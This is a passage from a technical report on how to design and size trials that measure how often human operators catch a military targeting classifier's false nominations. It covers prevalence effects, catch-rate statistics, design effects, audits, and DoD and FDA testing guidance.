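The most direct design, a *realistic-rate trial*, makes false nominations as rare in the trial as they will be in use. It requires no theory of how rarity affects people, but it assumes that the tester knows the rate in use and that operators settle into their normal way of working before scoring begins. Becker and colleagues gave their students 50 practice displays at the prevalence of the main task to let them adjust. Operators confirming nominations would need much longer to adjust to a false-nomination rate of 2%, because 50 nominations would include only one false nomination on average.

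Even with the right rate of false nominations, a trial can fail because operators who know it is about catching the machine's mistakes will expect some, and may check more carefully than they would after months of routine work. The radiologists who read planted mammograms in their ordinary screening queue did not have this problem, since they did not know which cases were planted. A military tester could similarly plant false nominations in exercises that operators attend for other reasons. Planting them in live operations would be dangerous unless the system reliably stopped an accepted one from becoming a strike request.

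The other weakness is the small number of false nominations. An operator who judges 200 nominations at a false nomination rate of 1% has a 13% chance of seeing none. At 0.1%, the chance is 82%, so most operators would finish the session without a false nomination to catch.

### One false nomination after a long correct run

When the rate is very low, the tester can instead give each operator a long series of true nominations followed by a single false one. Molloy and Parasuraman did this in their study of automation that failed once. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether they had already seen it fail.

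The result is the share of operators who catch the first mistake they see. Using it as a catch rate for all false nominations assumes that operators in the field have usually also seen a long run of true nominations, with no recent mistake to put them on guard. Whether this is true depends on the false-nomination rate, p. If mistakes occur at random, the share that follow at least *n* true nominations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 2%, only 13% of false nominations follow a run of 100 or more, compared with 90% at a rate of 0.1%.

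A trial that shows each operator one false nomination after a few hours of correct ones suits a dense scene, where false nominations are extremely rare, but is probably too pessimistic for a sparse one. It may still be too optimistic about operators with months of experience, because a few hours of correct nominations cannot reproduce the effect of those months. One answer per operator is not enough to estimate anyone's d′ or criterion. The result also depends heavily on which false nomination the tester picks. If every operator sees the same school bus, the trial measures only how many of them can recognise that bus. Different operators should therefore see different false nominations, and none should hear from an earlier participant that the mistake comes at the end.

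### Fitting a curve through several rates

A third option is to test separate groups of operators at several rates, such as 50%, 20% and 5%, and fit a curve to the results. This shows how strongly rarity affects operators in the actual task, which neither of the previous designs can do. One reasonable curve comes from the formula for the criterion that makes the fewest errors:

c = a + b · ln((1 − p)/p)

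Here a is the criterion c when half of nominations are false, and b is how far c moves as false nominations become rarer. An ideal operator who considered both kinds of error equally bad would have a = 0 and b = 1/d′. The catch rate is Φ(d′/2 − c).

The curve is fairly reliable between the tested rates, provided that the groups are alike and nothing else changes with the rate, but much less reliable below the lowest of them. The table compares catch rates on the criterion curve with those on a straight line fitted to the catch rates at the three tested rates. It uses a hypothetical operator with d′ = 2 who moves halfway to the best criterion, so a = 0 and b = 0.25.

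| False-nomination rate | Tested? | Catch rate on the criterion curve | Catch rate on the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 84% | 85% |
| 20% | Yes | 74% | 70% |
| 5% | Yes | 60% | 63% |
| 2% | No | 51% | 61% |
| 0.1% | No | 23% | 61% |

The two shapes differ by no more than four percentage points at the tested rates, so a trial with 100 false nominations at each rate could not reliably distinguish them. At a rate of 0.1%, however, the operator would catch almost three times as many false nominations under one shape as under the other. The published search experiments do not show which shape is right at such low rates.

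The catch rate also may not change smoothly as false nominations become rarer. When 5% of nominations are false, an operator regularly sees the machine make mistakes and has some idea of how often it does. At 0.1%, an operator may work for days without seeing one and stop opening the second image. Results from higher rates would not reveal that change in how the operator works. A tester who cannot go as low as the false nomination rate in use should report the catch rate at the lowest rate tested and say that the catch rate in use may well be lower.

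### Correcting an enriched trial afterwards

Enriched trials are useful for finding out which kinds of machine error mislead people. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each assessed ten intensive-care cases. Compared with working without AI predictions, they did 53–67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. The article recommends testing people separately with good, mediocre and poor AI output, because an average can hide rare but severe failures. But with ten cases per person, such a test cannot show how people respond to a misleading prediction after hundreds of good ones.

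A tester who uses an enriched trial to estimate the catch rate in use has to correct for the change in operators' criterion. Suppose that half of the nominations in the trial are false and that operators catch 84% of them while wrongly rejecting 16% of the true ones. Their d′ is 2 and their criterion is neutral. The tester cannot tell from this trial how far the criterion will move when only 2% of nominations are false. Even if d′ stays the same, the catch rate could be anywhere from 84%, if the criterion does not move, to 17%, if it moves to the point that minimizes errors.

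Operational logs could supply it. They show what share of nominations operators reject, and

share rejected = p · (catch rate) + (1 − p) · (wrongful-rejection rate)

With p = 2% and d′ = 2, only one criterion fits a given share of rejected nominations. If operators reject 3.4% of nominations in use, the wrongful-rejection rate must be about 2.4% and the catch rate about 51%. The method is attractive because the enriched trial costs little and the logs already exist.

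This reasoning assumes that operators can tell false nominations from true ones as well in use as they did in the trial. That may not hold. In the mammogram study, the same reasoning would have predicted a miss rate of 17% in the clinic, but the actual rate was 30%.

Skipped checks would cause a larger error. Suppose the operator from the earlier example, who checks only half of the nominations and so catches 42% of the false ones, had checked everything in the trial. The logs would show a rejection rate of 8.6%, which the correction would turn into a catch rate of 71%. Records of which images the operator opened would help expose the problem.

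If an operator catches every false nomination, the formula for d′ gives infinity. Caruso and colleagues used a standard correction, which replaces a score of 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases. An operator who catches all 20 false nominations then scores 97.5%, and one who catches all 200 scores 99.75%. The second operator's d′ is 0.85 higher only because the trial was longer. Using harder false nominations avoids this problem, but only if the classifier really produces them.

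Epping and colleagues tried another kind of correction. They asked some users for the probability that a cell was a blast, then adjusted each answer q with the formula

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α · ln(q / (1 − q)) + β

where f is the adjusted probability. They chose α and β to make the answers fit the truth on the images for which they had it. α spreads probabilities out or pulls them together, and β moves them all up or down. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback images, adjusting each person's answers raised the miss rate to almost 60%, because more of the blasts ended up below 50%. Averaging nine people's adjusted answers and then adjusting the average reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

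That is a large improvement in the final labels, but it doesn't predict what one operator would do at another rate. The method also needs a steady supply of cases with known answers. If an army collects probabilities from operators and considers a miss k times as bad as a wrongful rejection, it should reject any nomination whose probability of being false exceeds 1/(1 + k). When k = 49, that threshold is 2% rather than 50%.

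Of the four designs, a realistic-rate trial is the best basis for estimating a catch rate, wherever an army has the resources to run one. The tester should record each operator's first false nomination separately from later ones, which gives some of the information from a single-failure trial without running one. The tester can add an enriched block to measure d′ and identify the most deceptive kinds of error, but it should come last so that it cannot affect behaviour in the realistic part.

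### What else has to match

What operators hear before a trial also affects how many false nominations they catch, though less than what they see during it. Epping and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which students knew the share of blasts before each block and then got no feedback. When the share was 10%, they missed 51% of the blasts. Testers should therefore give operators the same figure for the classifier's reliability, in the same wording, that operators in the field will get.

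The tone of the briefing should also match the field. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the task. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people searching for letters but not those searching mammograms. If a trial opens with a speech about civilian casualties and shifts in the field don't, the trial may measure operators who are more careful than usual.

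Practice should have the same false-nomination rate as the operators' real training. Instructors like to show plenty of mistakes, so practice can easily include too many. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, found that prevalence and feedback in one block had persistent effects on later decisions. If real training includes many false nominations, the trial needs enough ordinary work between training and scoring for their effect to fade as it would in the field.

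Feedback is the hardest condition to reproduce. Caruso and colleagues recommend matching it to the real task, because studies that give feedback after every decision may overestimate the low-prevalence effect in jobs where people get little feedback. If operators in the field hear only about true nominations they rejected, the trial should give feedback only on those. If nobody knows what feedback operators get, the safest default is to run one group with no feedback and another with feedback only on rejected true nominations.

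The trial should also include the operator's other duties, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency arises when tasks compete for attention. It should reproduce the length of the queue and the pressure to clear it as well.

False nominations may also be spaced differently in a trial than in real use. Testers usually shuffle the cases, which spreads false nominations evenly through the session. A real classifier is more likely to make them in clusters, because whatever causes one error tends to stay in view. Of 20 false nominations in a week, 15 might come from one afternoon over a town with a crane depot. Operators might miss the first of these and catch most of the rest, then miss the five that turn up singly on other days. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, treat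 repeated targets and expected targets as possible separate causes of the prevalence effect, and a cluster would involve both. A shuffled trial could match the operators' average catch rate by luck, but it would not reproduce this pattern of catches and misses.

Operators' errors also cluster. *Error-prone states in visual search* re-analysed several sets of search data and found that people made another error soon after the last one more often than chance would predict, especially in tasks without feedback. If an operator's attention lapses during a cluster of false nominations, several could get through. Replaying the classifier's recorded sequences in their original order would preserve the machine's clusters and give the operator's lapses a realistic chance of coinciding with them.

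The false nominations should also come from those recordings. Randomly chosen lorries would probably be too easy, and images engineers designed to fool people might be too hard. The tester needs objects that the actual version of the classifier nominated in error, in proportion to how often it makes each kind of mistake, with the same labels and confidence scores it gave them. An update to the classifier may remove the easy mistakes and leave the deceptive ones, so a catch rate measured with one version may not apply to the next.

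### Estimating the rate in use

The false-nomination rate depends on the scene as well as the classifier, so it has to reflect the places where the army will use the system. Before deployment, the developer can estimate the rate by running the classifier over recorded imagery from similar places and having analysts establish what each nominated object was. Once the system is in use, an audit of real nominations gives a better estimate.

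The number of rejections is a poor measure of the number of false nominations, because it includes true nominations that operators wrongly rejected and omits false ones they accepted. An audit therefore has to sample both rejections and acceptances. Suppose operators have reviewed 10,000 nominations, accepting 9,700 and rejecting 300. Auditors examine all 300 rejections and find 120 false nominations. They also examine a random tenth of the acceptances, or 970, and find 8 false nominations, which implies about 80 among all 9,700.

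| Operators' decision | Nominations | Audited | False in the audit | Estimated false in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 300 | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| Accepted | 9,700 | 970 | 8 | 80 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,270 | 128 | 200 |

The false-nomination rate is therefore about 2%. Counting every rejection as a false nomination would have given 3%, and counting only the confirmed ones would have given 1.2%. The audit also gives a direct estimate of the catch rate, 120 out of 200 or 60%, without a trial. That estimate is imprecise because it rests on only eight accepted false nominations. By chance alone, the true number of false nominations among all acceptances could be anywhere from about 35 to 158, which means a false-nomination rate between 1.5% and 2.8% and a catch rate between 43% and 77%.

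Nominations that nobody can verify are a bigger problem. Suppose auditors could not decide on 50 of the 970 acceptances because a strike had destroyed the object or the only image was blurred. If all 50 were false, the false-nomination rate would be 7%. Such cases may well be false more often than the rest, since poor images make mistakes more likely, so leaving them out could understate the rate. The audit should report the rate both with and without them. The auditors should not know what the operator decided or what label the classifier gave, or they may repeat the operator's or the classifier's mistakes.

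The calculation should also be done separately for each kind of scene, because a trial set at the overall rate may not match any of them. For example, an overall rate of 2% could combine many nominations in open country, 0.1% of them false, with fewer in towns, 10% of them false.

### When the rate is uncertain

Often the best available estimate of the false nomination rate will be a range. The number of false nominations that operators accept depends on how many there are as well as on the catch rate, so running the trial at the lowest plausible rate isn't necessarily cautious, even though the catch rate is likely to be worst there. The table uses the same invented operator as before, with d′ = 2 and a criterion halfway to the one that minimizes errors.

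| False-nomination rate | Catch rate | False nominations accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 33 |
| 2% | 51% | 10 |
| 0.5% | 37% | 3 |

A tester who knows only that the false-nomination rate lies between 0.5% and 10% should test near both ends, because the catch rate is worst near 0.5% and the harm is worst near 10%. If there is money for only one trial, the low end is the better choice. The tester can then combine the catch rate from that trial with a false-nomination rate of 10% to get a pessimistic figure. Here that would be 63 accepted false nominations per 1,000, almost twice the number operators would accept if the rate were actually 10%.

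Even that is not a guaranteed upper limit, because it assumes that operators catch a larger share of false nominations as these become more common. The experiments on feedback suggest this may not hold for operators who never learn whether they were right. The limit also assumes that operators have adjusted to the current rate. An operator who has spent weeks reviewing nominations of massed armour, almost all of them true, may take time to notice that false ones are more common in a new scene. Testers could measure this delay by raising the rate from low to high without telling operators, then counting the false nominations they accept before they adapt.

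## How many nominations and operators a trial needs

A trial with a realistic rate of false nominations takes a lot of operator time, because operators spend nearly all of it on true nominations, while the precision of the catch rate depends on how many false ones they judge. Testers need to decide how precise the catch rate must be before they can estimate how much operator time the trial will take.

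### Measuring one catch rate

Suppose operators catch a share q of all false nominations, and a trial shows them n. By chance, the measured catch rate will differ somewhat from q. If every decision is independent of the others, the standard deviation of this error is √(q(1 − q)/n), and about 95 trials in 100 land within 1.96 standard deviations of the truth. For a margin of error e, the tester therefore needs

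n = 1.96² · q(1 − q) / e²

With a catch rate near 70% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 81. Halving the margin to 5 points raises n to 323. The next table shows how long operators would take to judge 81 false nominations and the true ones that come with them, assuming 20 seconds per decision.

| False-nomination rate | Nominations in the trial | Hours of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 162 | 0.9 |
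| 10% | 810 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 4,050 | 22.5 |
| 1% | 8,100 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 81,000 | 450 |

If operators took two minutes over each nomination, the trial at 1% would take 270 hours and the one at 0.1% would take 2,700.

A margin of 10 points is also wide, since operators who catch 60% of false nominations accept twice as many as operators who catch 80%. The margin matters more when operators are better, because a small change in a high catch rate is a large proportional change in misses. A trial with 81 false nominations can measure a 30% miss rate to within a third of its value. Measuring a 5% miss rate that precisely takes 657 false nominations, or 365 hours at a false nomination rate of 1%.

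Showing that operators are bad at catching errors can take a much smaller trial. Suppose a manufacturer claims a catch rate of 90%, and operators miss five of the first ten false nominations. If the claim were true, five or more misses would occur in only about one trial in 600. The tester could reasonably stop there if the test plan had set the stopping rule in advance. A tester who instead checks the results after every miss and stops when they look bad enough will reject some good systems.

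### Comparing two conditions

A tester who wants to know whether rarity affects operators has to compare catch rates at two false-nomination rates. For catch rates of q₁ and q₂, the usual approximation for the number of false nominations in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₁ − q₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

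If rarity lowered the catch rate from 93% to 70%, as in the original search experiment, the tester would need about 41 false nominations in each condition. (Some stricter versions of the test require about 50.) Operators would finish in under half an hour if half of the nominations were false, but they would need almost 23 hours if only 1% were. Adding false nominations to the 50% condition helps only a little. With 200 in that condition, the tester would still need 33 in the 1% condition.

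Smaller effects take far more data to detect. The hypothetical operator in the earlier curve-fitting example caught 84% of false nominations when 50% of nominations were false, and 74% when 20% were. Detecting that difference takes 257 false nominations per condition. A trial with 41 per condition would detect it only about one time in five, so a finding of "no significant difference" in a trial that size is not evidence that rarity is harmless.

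### When operators miss nothing

If operators catch every false nomination, the formula for the margin of error gives zero, as though the trial had proved that they never miss one. A better approach is to calculate the highest true miss rate at which this result would not be surprising.

If the miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent decisions is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 30 false nominations without a miss, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 10%. One miss among the 30 raises the limit to about 15%.

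Lowering the limit to 1% requires 300 false nominations without a miss, or 167 hours of decisions at a false-nomination rate of 1%. Even operators who catch 93% of false nominations will get through 30 without a miss only 11% of the time. An army that requires a perfect score on 30 for deployment will therefore reject most groups this good, yet a group that passes could still have a miss rate of almost 10%.

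### Repeated decisions by one operator

All these calculations assume independent decisions. Eighty-one decisions by a single operator are not independent, because they all depend on that operator's eyesight, training and habits. If the operator is unusually careless, the results will be worse than average, and showing that operator more nominations will measure their performance more precisely but will not correct the error.

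Survey statisticians handle this problem with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the sample a study needs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

In this formula, m is the number of false nominations per operator, and r is the correlation between two decisions by the same operator. If all operators are equally good, r is 0 and clustering loses no information. If each operator catches either every false nomination or none, r is 1, and each operator contributes only as much information as a single decision.

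Suppose that r is 0.1 and each operator judges eight false nominations. The design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, so the tester needs 138 false nominations (81 × 1.7). That takes 18 operators, who would judge 144 between them. At a rate of 1%, each operator would review 800 nominations in about four and a half hours, and the whole trial would take 80 hours instead of 45.

Even an r of 0.1 means that operators' own catch rates have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points when the average catch rate is 70%. No published study gives r for target confirmation, but Buser and colleagues' figures for airport screeners (125 fictional threats per screener for a reliability of 0.7, and 214 for 0.8) allow a rough estimate for a related job. The standard formula linking reliability to the number of test items, m·r / [1 + (m − 1)r], gives an r of about 0.02 in both cases.

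That may be too low for confirming operators. The screeners did the same job every day and learned immediately whether they had missed a projection, which probably made them more alike. A newly trained group could vary more, especially if some operators open the second image and others don't. A pilot trial would help, but it would also need a fair number of operators because r describes differences between people.

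### Many operators or few

A trial can reach the same precision with many operators who each see one false nomination or with fewer who each see several. The table uses an r of 0.1, a false-nomination rate of 1% and 20 seconds per decision. Each row gives at least the precision of 81 independent decisions.

| Operators | False nominations each | False nominations in total | Hours per operator | Hours in total |
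|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 81 | 0.6 | 45 |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 1.7 | 67 |
| 18 | 8 | 144 | 4.4 | 80 |
| 12 | 19 | 228 | 10.6 | 127 |
| 10 | 39 | 390 | 21.7 | 217 |

When r is 0.1, eight operators cannot provide the required 81 decisions' worth of information, however many false nominations each one sees. Each operator contributes at most 1/r, or ten, decisions' worth, so eight contribute at most 80. If r were 0.02, ten operators could reach the target with ten false nominations each.

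The top row requires the least operator time, but the table leaves out recruitment and training, which would probably cost far more than half an hour of an operator's work. Half an hour is also too short for anyone to settle into a routine, so each operator would need a longer run of true nominations before the false one. At a false-nomination rate of 0.1%, this problem largely disappears, because an operator would review about 1,000 nominations over five and a half hours to see one false one.

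The trials in these rows also measure different things. The design effect treats an operator's decisions as interchangeable, but operators are probably more likely to miss their first false nomination than a later one. With the miss rates from the earlier example (20% for the first and 5% for the rest), 81 operators with one false nomination each would catch about 80%, and 18 operators with eight each would catch about 93%, even if both trials were accurate.

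Each operator has only one first false nomination, so a tester measuring the catch rate for first false nominations needs another operator for every observation. If the true rate is 70%, a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires 81 operators. The sonar study had usable data from 36 trained people, which would give a margin of 15 points, and 18 operators would give a margin of 21.

Having 40 operators judge three false nominations each looks like a reasonable compromise when 1% of nominations are false. The margin of error would be about 9 points for the overall catch rate and about 14 points for the catch rate on first false nominations. The trial would also show whether operators improve after their first false nomination, if the improvement is large. An army that can spare only a dozen operators would do better to run the trial anyway and report a wide margin than to gather hundreds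 of decisions from them and treat each one as independent.

Deciding which error counts as the first is complicated, because an operator who accepts a false nomination and never finds out learns nothing from it. The next one is still the first mistake that operator could notice. The tester should therefore record both how many false nominations have appeared and how many each operator has caught.

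### Different operators, same pictures

Decisions can also cluster around images, because a false nomination that fools one operator may well fool the rest. When every operator judges every image, the design effect gains another term:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r + (k − 1)s

where k is the number of operators and s is the correlation between two decisions about the same image. With 18 operators, eight images, an r of 0.1 and an s of 0.2, the design effect is 5.1. The 144 decisions are then worth only about 28 independent ones, and the margin of error is 17 points instead of 10.

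The remedy is to give each operator different false nominations, but analysts have to find them first. If 1% of nominations are false, finding 144 different false ones means checking about 14,400 nominations from recorded imagery. At two minutes each, the analysts would need 480 hours, six times as long as the operators spend on the trial.

Testers will want to reuse such costly images after each software update. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US medical regulator's guidance on testing software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images, warns that repeated use of a test set can tune both the software and the people reading the images to that set. Its recommended safeguards include drawing cases at random from a growing collection, limiting how often anyone can use each case, recruiting new readers for every study and keeping the software's developers away from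 the images. New operators matter just as much in target confirmation, because someone who remembers the crane from last year's trial can identify it from memory.

### What the results should include

A statement such as "operators caught 73% of false nominations" leaves out most of what a commander needs to know. The next table gives fuller results for an invented trial with 18 operators.

| Item | Invented result |
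|---|---|
| False-nomination rate | 1% in the trial; between 0.5% and 2% expected in use |
| Practice | 200 nominations per operator, none false |
| Order of errors | Eight false nominations per operator, spaced as in the classifier's recordings |
| Catch rate, first false nomination | 11 of 18, or 61% (95% interval 39% to 80%) |
| Catch rate, later false nominations | 94 of 126, or 75% (65% to 84%) |
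| Wrongful rejections | 428 of 14,256, or 3.0% (1.9% to 4.1%) |
| Residual misidentification rate at the trial's rate | 39 of 14,400, or 0.27% (0.18% to 0.37%) |

The error rate, the order of errors and the practice operators had show how much reason they had to expect a mistake. The results should also give each operator's scores, without names. An average of 73% could come from 18 people of similar ability, or from 13 who caught nearly every error and five who caught almost none. Replacing a few operators would solve most of the problem only in the second case.

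Each operator contributes 792 of the trial's more than 14,000 true nominations, and an operator's decisions may be correlated. If all the decisions were independent, the margin of error for the wrongful rejection rate would be less than 0.3 points. Even a correlation of 0.02 gives a design effect of almost 17, which makes the margin about four times as wide.

The interval for the residual misidentification rate in the table applies only where 1% of nominations are false. To forecast the rate in use, the tester has to allow for uncertainty about the false-nomination rate as well. Combining the lower rate of 0.5% with the best plausible catch rate, and the higher rate of 2% with the worst, gives between 0.9 and 7.3 accepted false nominations per 1,000. Most of that range comes from the false-nomination rate, which varies by a factor of four, while the miss rate varies by a factor of about two.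 In this example, an audit of real nominations would improve the forecast more than a larger trial would. (The calculation also assumes that the catch rate stays the same between 0.5% and 2%, so the true uncertainty is somewhat greater.)

### What official guidance asks for

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of systems that use AI, requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict what a system will do, and how well they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. For an operator who confirms nominations, this would naturally include rejecting false ones. The manual doesn't specify how often mistakes should appear in the test.

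The manual also requires testers to define what counts as an adequate test. Its examples concern the data used to test the software, such as how closely they match the operational environment, rather than the number of operators or how many errors each one sees. A test plan could apparently meet the requirement on unexpected behaviour whether it showed operators one false nomination or made half of all nominations false. The manual does call for simulation to support tests of infrequent and dangerous conditions, and simulation would suit a long series of nominations with few errors. It refers testers to two other departmental documents for analysis and reporting. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list published under the department's new name, showed the manual still in force in July 2026, with no changes recorded.

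The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, gives more detailed advice on operators. It recommends measuring whether users' trust matches the system's performance under different operating conditions, and whether they know the system's limitations. It also recommends assessing training on representative personnel, "not engineers, contractors, or 'golden' crews". Because people often become less engaged as AI takes over their tasks, it suggests evaluating them again after the system enters service. This advice would improve a trial of operators who confirm nominations, but the guidebook's section on how people work with the system does not say how often operators should encounter the system's errors.

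Elsewhere, the guidebook does treat frequency as important. It notes that a model that always predicts "no terrorist attack" would be almost perfectly accurate and completely useless. It also advises checking whether the data used to build a model reflect how often different categories and situations occur. Applying the same check to the nominations operators see in a trial would be a small extension.

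The FDA guidance allows studies to include extra abnormal cases, partly because a study in a working clinic may need an impractical number of patients when a disease is rare. But FDA warns that this enrichment "will likely alter reader performance", and the appendix uses the term *context bias* for the errors that arise when abnormal cases are much more common in a study than in practice. FDA advises manufacturers to weigh the amount of enrichment against such biases but sets no minimum or maximum prevalence. The guidance is not binding, though FDA still lists it as final.

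Several of its recommendations would work well for target confirmation. Manufacturers should justify the number of readers and the number of cases, and specify the statistical analysis in advance. Their confidence intervals should account for differences between readers and between cases, as the design effects above do. If readers see the same cases in two sessions, the sessions should be at least four weeks apart so that the readers don't remember the images. An army that tests the same operators on the same images at two false-nomination rates would need a similar gap.

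However, the medical studies address an easier question. FDA mainly wants to know whether readers do better with the software than without it. Enrichment affects readers in both conditions, so some of its effect may cancel out in the comparison. A commander who wants to know how many false nominations operators will accept needs the catch rate itself, and the full effect of enrichment remains in that estimate.

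The guidance also advises against enriching a study with cases chosen by how the software performed on them. An enriched trial of confirming operators cannot follow that advice, because a false nomination is a case the software got wrong.
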